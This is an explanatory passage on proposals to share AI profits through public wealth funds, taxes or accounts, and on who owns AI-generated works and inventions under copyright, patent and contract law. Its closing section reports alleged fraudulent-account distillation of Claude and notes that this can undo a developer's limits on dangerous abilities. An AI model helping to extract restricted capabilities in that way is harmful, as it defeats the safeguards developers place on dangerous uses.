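The fund's shares are worth $65 billion at the $1.3 trillion valuation reported at the end of November. For comparison, the flotation raised $81.3 billion from new investors.

Since the fund is part of Anthropic, whoever controls the company presumably controls the fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, citing a draft of the share prospectus, reports that the seven founders control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters. They decide by majority how to vote it, so four people can outvote every other shareholder. The Class A shares sold to the public carry one vote each. Even if all their owners agreed, they couldn't abolish or enlarge the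 fund in a shareholder vote that the founders opposed.

The one other check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to protect its mission and that elects a majority of the board. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. The public has no vote on how the fund spends its money. A government could change that by law, and Sanders's bill would go further by taking half of each class of shares. Anthropic would then have to issue a second Class F share to the Treasury, which could end the founders' majority.

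### What each would pay

If a fund owns a share $s$ of a sector worth $V$ and pays out a fraction $y$ of its value each year to $N$ people, each person receives

$$\frac{s\,V\,y}{N}.$$

The table assumes a payout of 4%, a little more cautious than the bill's 5%, and 340 million people. The first two rows assume Sanders's figure of $14 trillion for the whole sector. The third uses $852 billion for OpenAI and $1.3 trillion for Anthropic.

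| What the fund owns | Yearly payment per person | If share prices halve | If they fall by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the sector | $824 | $412 | $165 |
| 5% of the sector | $82 | $41 | $16 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic only | $13 | $6 | $3 |
| 5% of Anthropic only | $8 | $4 | $2 |

Even the largest payment is less than a typical full-time US worker earns in a week. The smaller funds would achieve more by concentrating the money. Anthropic's fund could pay $26,000 a year to 100,000 people who had lost their jobs with the same $2.6 billion that would give every American $8.

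The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002. The economist Dean Baker thinks AI is most likely in a massive bubble. He points out that Nvidia's market value peaked at roughly 20% of US GDP, while Microsoft's peaked at less than 6% in the late 1990s. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but anyone who relied on the yearly payment would still lose income.

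A fund can soften such a fall by basing payments on its average value over several years. The Sanders bill averages over only one year, while Alaska uses five. If AI shares halved and stayed there, a five-year average would drop by 10% in the first year, so people would receive $741 instead of $412. The fund would then be paying out 7.2% of its remaining value and selling shares while prices were low. Even with five-year averaging, Alaska's payments have varied a lot, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

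The payments might rise when people needed them most, because the companies that make AI would probably be worth more if it replaced many workers. If AI disappointed investors, fewer people would have lost their jobs. A fund would work poorly if AI replaced workers but competition kept AI cheap. Most of the gains would then go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, while the fund held shares in companies that earned little.

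### Income without control

Governments and companies already separate the right to a company's income from control over it. The US government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it has a claim on income but little control. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel gives it a veto over some decisions but no share of the profits. Anthropic's strategic partners hold shares with minimal voting rights, and because the company expects to pay no dividends, they can for now profit only by selling their shares.

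Sanders wants the public to have both income and control. The reports of the 5% plan don't mention votes, but even if the stake carried votes, 5% would rarely decide anything, and at Anthropic it couldn't overturn the founders' decisions.

Non-voting shares pay the same dividends as voting shares, so they share the gains equally well and give politicians less opportunity to interfere. A law is a more direct way to control how companies test and release models, and it can bind every developer, including those below the bill's threshold and those whose shares the fund doesn't own. Voting shares are most useful for decisions that are hard to write into a law, such as how much of its computing power a company should use for safety research.

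### Taxes instead of shares

The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits without owning any shares. That leaves $79 of every $100 in profit, and the owner of 5% of the company has a claim on $3.95 of it. Raising the tax rate to just under 25% would bring in the same amount as the 5% stake. Matching a 50% stake would require a rate of 60.5%.

Like the Windfall Clause, a profits tax brings in little while AI developers spend their revenue on expansion. But it can cover the whole economy, so it would collect from a bank or law firm that became much more profitable by using cheap AI.

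Capital gains taxes fall on people who have already become rich from AI shares. The top federal rate is 23.8%, but owners pay only when they sell. Someone with $10 billion in gains could hold the shares for life and borrow against them, and under current law the heirs would owe no income tax on those gains. A higher rate, which Amodei has suggested, would raise more from people who sell but would also discourage selling. Congress would probably have to tax the gains at death as well.

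Governments could also tax AI use, for example by the token. OpenAI and Anthropic together have sales of about $118 billion a year, so a 10% tax would raise $11.8 billion if customers bought as much as before. That is about $35 per American, nearly three times what a 5% stake in the two companies would pay, and the government would collect it even if neither company made a profit. But hospitals and schools would pay the tax too, and some customers would avoid it by switching to open-weight models on their own machines.

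Economists have mostly been wary of taxes like this. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that a robot tax makes sense only while workers who can no longer change occupation are still in the labour force, and that the best rate is zero once they retire. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood argue that if AI displaces human labour, consumption taxes may at first become the main source of revenue. A consumption tax collects AI gains when their owners spend them, whichever company earned them. It takes a larger share of income from poor people, so a government would have to return some of the money to them.

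*A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (Saez and Zucman, 2022) proposes a tax that resembles the 5% plan. Large companies would owe 0.2% of their market value each year and could pay in new shares. On a $14 trillion sector, this would raise $28 billion a year, the same as a 4% payout from a 5% stake. The government could sell the shares immediately, so it would never become a large owner. The tax seems better than the 5% plan if income is the only aim, although Congress could repeal it more easily than it could take back money from a fund that already paid every voter.

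### Individual accounts

The government could divide the shares among people instead of keeping them in one fund. If it owned 5% of a $14 trillion sector, each American would get an account worth about $2,060. A later Congress could not easily spend that money on something else, and no commission would hold a large block of votes.

But people who needed cash would sell their shares first, probably to richer investors, and ownership would become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply. A rule against early sales would prevent this, but it would also stop someone who had lost a job from using the money. People born later would get nothing unless the government kept adding shares. The existing Trump Accounts have the opposite gap. The government deposits $1,000 only for children born from 2025 to 2028, but the workers whom AI may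 displace soonest are already adults.

Accounts therefore suit a policy meant to build savings over decades, while a common fund is better if the money is meant for people who lose income.

### Would the government regulate its own companies?

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that public ownership would give the government a reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI even where it is unsuitable. If a safety rule reduced the sector's value by $100 billion, a fund with half of the shares would lose $50 billion, and one with 5% would lose $5 billion. The government already loses tax revenue when profits fall, but a 50% stake would make this conflict of interest much larger.

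DeHaven adds that the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. The American Action Forum expects companies to use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Sanders's bill partly reduces this danger, because the fund would also own half of any new US competitor that grew large enough. But the fund would own no part of DeepSeek or other foreign developers, so it would lose money whenever an American company switched to a free Chinese model. Officials might therefore be tempted to restrict such models and present the restrictions as a safety measure.

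Baker objects that the fund would give more power to a president who might abuse it. The bill lets the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has struck down similar limits at other agencies. Non-voting shares would protect against abuse better than these limits.

Norway deals with the conflict by having its oil fund invest only in foreign companies. A US fund that owned 5% of each AI developer could do something similar by gradually selling those shares and buying a wide range of shares worldwide. It would then have less reason to protect AI companies and would lose less in a crash, although it would gain less if AI shares kept rising. Sanders's fund couldn't do this without giving up the control he wants.

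### Can the government take shares?

The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. The government must pay compensation when it takes private property, but not when it collects a tax. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a programme requiring farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking. Shareholders would argue that requiring companies to hand over shares is also a taking. The government could answer that Congress has wide power to tax, and that the companies would issue new shares and investors would keep their existing ones.

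Another dispute would be over whether the tax is "direct". The Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax, such as a tax on land, among the states by population, which would be impractical here. The bill therefore describes its tax as an excise on AI activity, but the amount depends on how many shares a company has, not on how much AI it sells. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can tax gains that owners haven't yet realised, so the outcome is uncertain.

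Donated shares avoid most of these problems if the donation is really voluntary. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* notes that the administration got its existing stakes through the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act and the conversion of government loans. Companies usually received something in return, as Intel did when the government invested $8.9 billion. An AI developer waiting for approval to release a model might feel that it had to donate, even if the donation was formally voluntary.

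Ordinary savers would also pay for part of either plan. If someone has $100,000 in a pension account, with a quarter of it in the AI businesses that Sanders's bill covers, the new shares would reduce the value of those savings by $12,500. At $824 a year, the payments would take about 15 years to make up the loss. A family of four with the same savings would recover the money in less than four years, and people with no shares would gain from the start. The richest tenth of US households own most of the shares, so the bill would still redistribute a great deal. If OpenAI donated new shares, it would also dilute the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

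### People outside the United States

Sanders's bill justifies the tax by calling AI a product of "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs and computer code. Much of that material came from people in other countries, who would receive nothing. Dividing the $280 billion payout from a 50% stake among everyone alive would give each person about $34 a year, but Congress seems unlikely to vote for that. Anthropic's fund is freer to spend money abroad, though the company hasn't promised to.

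Other governments can try to get a share for their own citizens. On 25 November 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he agreed "in principle" with an AI wealth fund and had asked two ministries to study how it might work and to look at Sanders's proposal, according to News' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026). Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* notes that the government hasn't explained who would finance the fund, who would qualify for payments or when they might start.

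Malaysia can set conditions for companies that want to build there, though it can't take half of OpenAI or Nvidia. Anwar's example was a $15 billion investment by Google, which must spend 600 million ringgit ($146 million) on water supply in the state of Negeri Sembilan and give 1,000 young Malaysians advanced AI training. The water project costs about 1% of the investment. If Google instead gave Malaysia a 5% stake in whatever the $15 billion builds, paying out 4% of the stake's value each year would give each of the country's roughly 34 million people less than $1 a year.

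In Malaysiakini's *避免AI发展扩大贫富差距，政府或设AI财富基金*, Anwar compares such conditions to the minimum wage, which multinational companies at first opposed and then had to accept. He admits that investors may stay away if the conditions are too strict. Malaysia could avoid that risk by buying AI shares on the stock market, as Norway's fund does, but it would have to pay full price, and poorer countries could afford very few.

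## Who owns what an AI system produces: Thaler v. Perlmutter and after

A public fund that owned half of OpenAI would have no claim on the drugs, software or designs that customers made with the company's models. Rights in those products depend on the contracts customers accept when they open an account and on copyright and patent law, which in the United States require a human author or inventor.

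### Why a machine can't be an author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a system he called the Creativity Machine and asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture it had generated, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Office refused because no human had created the work. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, an appeals court did the same on 18 March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

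The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so the appeals court looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) pointed out that an author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and a machine can't own property. Protection normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a surviving spouse or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. The court concluded that these provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. It did not treat any one of them as decisive. Married women in the nineteenth century, for instance, often couldn't own copyrights but were still authors. The Copyright Office had also adopted the rule that authors must be human in 1973, before Congress passed the Act.

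Thaler's best counterargument was that companies count as authors of their employees' work, although they, like machines, have no lifespan or family. The court replied that an employer is only "considered" the author, which passes on rights that began with a human creator, and the Creativity Machine had no such rights to pass on. This reading relies heavily on one word, but the rest of the Act supports it. Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative machines. Millett answered that machines don't respond to economic incentives, and that people can still claim copyright in works they make with AI.

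The case did not settle how much a person has to contribute to a work made with AI for it to be copyrighted. Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he hadn't argued this before the Copyright Office, so the judges wouldn't consider it. They also left open whether the Constitution requires a human author. If it doesn't, Congress could change the rule.

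### Prompts and human editing

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output, because a prompt conveys an idea and, with current systems, the user has too little control over how the output expresses it. The Office asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, size or expression, or mention the human hand that held the newspaper in the result. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

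In the Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt many times doesn't make someone the author of the output, because each revision only produces another chance result and copyright isn't based on effort. But people can own what they add to an AI output, or the way they arrange it.

| Work | What the person contributed | Result at the Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* | Nothing, according to the application | Refused |
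| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | More than 600 prompts, then some editing | Refused, because the applicant claimed the whole image |
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book | The text and the arrangement of AI images | Registered, without the individual images |
| *Rose Enigma* | A hand drawing that the AI system reworked | Registered for the parts of the drawing still visible |

PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* adds that the creator of the image tool Invoke was able to register copyright in an AI-generated image in 2025 because it contained enough human authorship. It also notes that the rule more or less relies on people being honest, since it is hard to prove that somebody used AI.

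Jason Allen is suing the Copyright Office over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with the image generator Midjourney and which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He compares Midjourney to a camera and cites the 1884 Supreme Court case that recognised copyright in photographs. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) reports the Office's reply that Allen could have registered his later edits alone. The case was still pending on 25 November, and both sides had asked for a ruling without a trial (Myers, 2026, *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*).

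Allen has a point, because his 600 rounds of looking and correcting probably took more creative judgement than many of the snapshots that copyright protects. The Office can answer that a photographer chooses the angle, the light and the moment, while Allen mostly chose among results. This difference shrinks as image tools let users change one part of a picture and keep the rest, and the Office accepts that better control could change its conclusion.

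### Britain, China and Germany

In Britain, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works with no human author. It treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, but it is unclear whether that means the person who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model. It is also unclear how a work without a human author could pass the usual test of originality, which requires it to be the author's own intellectual creation. The government has leaned towards repealing the rule since it opened a consultation in December 2024, but only Parliament can do so.

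The Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI image in November 2023. A user named Li had generated a portrait of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and a blogger, Liu, had published it with a poem. The court found that the prompts, settings and repeated adjustments reflected Li's own aesthetic choices. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70. The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register the same image, so whether an AI image has an owner can depend on the country.

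A Munich court took a position between the two. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* reports that the court denied protection to AI images that were too generic and that nobody had reworked, but accepted that images with substantial human input could qualify for it.

### Inventions

Thaler also applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which normally means a person. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case too.

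The harder question is again what a person must contribute. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for a significant human contribution to each claimed invention, using a test that courts developed for co-inventors. It replaced this guidance in November 2025. Under the new guidance, examiners treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and apply the ordinary test of conception, which requires a person to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

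Even when AI is treated as a tool, the conception test can be hard for its users to meet. Someone who states a goal and receives a finished design may have had no definite idea of the design before reading it. Examiners normally accept the inventors an applicant names, so the problem is more likely to appear years later, when a competitor tries to have a valuable patent cancelled.

### The possible owners

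The user usually has the best claim to an output, because users choose the problem, often supply the material, and check whether the result is good. But someone who typed one sentence has done little to earn an exclusive right that could last a century, and could acquire thousands of such rights in a day.

Developers already charge for access to their models, which weakens the argument that they should also own the outputs because they built the models and paid for the computing. If they did, a few companies would hold rights in much of what other businesses write and design, and customers would have good reason to choose a different supplier.

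The people whose work trained the model made its abilities possible, but one answer may draw slightly on millions of texts, and nobody can calculate each writer's share. Paying for the training material itself is more practical. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims over pirated copies. The settlement gave the authors no rights in what Claude writes.

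If nobody owns an output, everyone can use it. This fits the purpose of US copyright, which Millett describes as benefiting the public by giving people a reason to create. People need little encouragement to generate a picture that costs a few cents. But after an AI proposes a drug molecule, someone has to pay for years of trials, and few companies would do that if competitors could copy the result at once.

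Ownership by the AI itself would have little practical meaning today. An AI system couldn't sign a licence or go to court, so whoever controlled the system would control its property. Millett left open the possibility that people might one day build machines that respond to economic incentives, and thought Congress should deal with that if it happens.

No single ownership rule suits everything AI systems produce. Under the US approach, people own what they contribute and anyone can use the rest. This works reasonably well for text and pictures but less well for inventions, whose development may go unfunded without the prospect of a patent.

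### What the contracts assign

Under both OpenAI's terms of use and Anthropic's commercial terms, the user owns the output and the developer transfers its rights, "if any", to the user. If no copyright exists, the user gets a promise that the developer won't claim the output, but no right against a stranger who copies it.

Suppose an agency generates a logo from prompts and sells it to a bakery. The contracts can settle ownership among the agency, the bakery and OpenAI. If another bakery copies the logo, copyright probably won't help in the United States, but a trademark would. Trademarks protect signs that customers associate with a business, regardless of who or what designed them.

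The terms also restrict what users do with outputs. OpenAI forbids passing them off as human work or using them to develop models that compete with its own. Anthropic's ban on competing uses covers products and services as well as models. Read literally, it could stop a software company from using Claude to write a rival programming assistant.

OpenAI has also considered taking a share of what customers discover. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing could emerge in fields such as drug discovery. OpenAI would have to negotiate such a deal, because its standard terms give users ownership of the output. A 2% royalty on a drug with $1 billion in annual sales would bring in $20 million a year. As long as several developers sell similar models, a drug company can refuse these terms and use another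 developer's model. It would have much less choice if only one model could do the work and its developer limited access.

### A drug candidate found with Claude

The business site Inc. Russia describes a project at Divergence Labs, which is developing a treatment for food allergies. The company wants to pull IgE, the antibody that triggers allergic reactions, off immune cells. Claude turned the company's goals into a detailed plan and designed about 35,000 antibody variants in a month, mostly by itself. In the first tests, 20 variants removed IgE from the cells, and three of them worked better than the standard drug. A company in this position might pick one of the three and want to keep competitors from selling it.

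Copyright wouldn't cover the molecule even if a person had designed it, because copyright protects expression rather than useful things. It would cover a report that the company's scientists wrote about the molecule.

A patent would be the most valuable right, but it requires a human inventor. US courts generally require the inventor of a molecule to have known its structure, and here the structure came from Claude. The company's scientists would have a weak claim if they had only asked for something that removes IgE, but a much stronger one if they had chosen which part of IgE to target and redesigned the molecule after seeing the laboratory results. The company should therefore record who made which decision and when. It could also patent a dose or a manufacturing method that its staff worked out themselves.

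Trade secret protection doesn't require a human inventor. It covers the molecule's sequence as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, which includes checking what the AI provider stores. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system in which business customers keep their data in cloud storage they control. But the sequence won't stay secret for the life of the drug. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, and once the drug is on sale a competitor can buy and analyse it.

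The contract with Anthropic stops Anthropic from claiming the molecule. It does nothing about a competitor that gets a similar molecule from another model.

The company would have one more protection, which doesn't depend on who invented the drug. For 12 years after approving a new biological drug, US regulators can't approve a copy that relies on the original company's trial data. A competitor could still run its own trials, but these are expensive and slow. A project like this could survive without a strong patent, though it would be worth less to investors.

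### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Nobody can own a theorem, because copyright covers only the wording of a proof and patents exclude abstract ideas. Mathematicians compete for credit instead. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI released them under an open-source licence with rules for citing them, but did not publish the prompts.

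An open-source licence lets people copy a work on certain conditions, which are enforceable mainly through copyright. If no person determined how the manuscripts express the proofs, the manuscripts probably have no US copyright, and readers could ignore the conditions. Citing the manuscripts would then be a matter of academic custom.

It is also too early to know how much credit the manuscripts deserve. OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

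In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it themselves, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Even if the accusation were true, copyright would give them little protection, because it doesn't cover ideas. They would have to rely on any promise of confidentiality in OpenAI's terms.

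Other mathematicians object to the control that a private model gives its developer. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which recommended that AI companies not test advanced problems on internal models. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* explains that the group feared a two-tier system in which the companies advance faster than everyone else. Even if OpenAI publishes the proofs, it still chooses which problems its model works on. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, Buckmaster also said that some young researchers now fear their own use of AI tools contributed to OpenAI's results. If they share less as a result, mathematics loses something even if the fear is unfounded.

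### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

A dispute in biology raises the same fear. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that Claude agents, with only high-level direction from scientists, had found an unusual enzyme system. CRISPR is the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. About 950 agents searched more than 200,000 related enzymes in 21 hours, and one found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

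Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen replied that his group had studied it for four years without publishing. He called the two results "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. His group had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Anthropic answered that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

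Mestre may well have found the pattern first, but that wouldn't show that Claude learned it from him. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that earlier research had already identified the enzyme and that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. Two groups searching similar DNA data could easily notice the same repeats. But Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 so that it could train on chats unless the user opted out, so outsiders can't use the terms to confirm its denial and have to take its word for what it did. An independent auditor could check by searching the training data for the group's unpublished text and sequences.

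Patent law would give Mestre's group little help. The United States, like most countries, favours whoever files first, and private research doesn't normally count against a later applicant. He would have to prove that Anthropic got the idea from him. Anthropic's announcement also made the pattern public, so in Europe it is probably too late for either side to patent what was disclosed, unless that side had already filed. Researchers who share unpublished findings with an AI service should probably use an account whose contract forbids training on their data, and file or publish before they are certain of everything.

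### Distillation and the ban on training rivals

Ownership of outputs also affects how quickly AI abilities spread, because a competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling its models. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also have, so such accounts are hard to identify by volume alone.

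Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own figures, but even if they are right, 150,000 exchanges is very little training data for a large model, so they probably contributed little to what DeepSeek's models can do.

Developers generally can't use copyright to stop distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Most of the answers have no human author, and the standard terms give the customer whatever rights the developer had. Without copyright, which binds everyone who copies a work, the developer has to rely on its contract with the account holder. If that customer posts a million answers online and another company trains on them, the contract doesn't bind that company.

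Suing an account holder is difficult too. The developer has to find out who was behind a false name, and Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. The developer must also prove its loss. If each of the 16 million answers was 2,000 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens, the accounts would have paid Anthropic about $800,000. Anthropic would therefore have to show how many sales it lost to the distilled models.

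A defendant might also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. In 2022 a US appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken the site's terms of service by copying its song lyrics. The court held that Genius was in effect trying to enforce a copyright it didn't own. A ban on training competing models restricts more than copying, so a court might enforce it, but that is far from certain.

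A stronger ban has drawbacks. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and a right to stop others from learning from those models' answers would protect the companies from the treatment they gave authors. It would also help the largest developers keep competitors out. The best argument for a ban is safety, because distillation can undo a developer's decision to limit access to a dangerous ability.

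That argument is a better case for a narrow law against using fake accounts to extract dangerous abilities than for ownership of every answer. Even a narrow law would be hard to apply abroad, so developers will still depend mostly on identity checks, monitoring and account closures.
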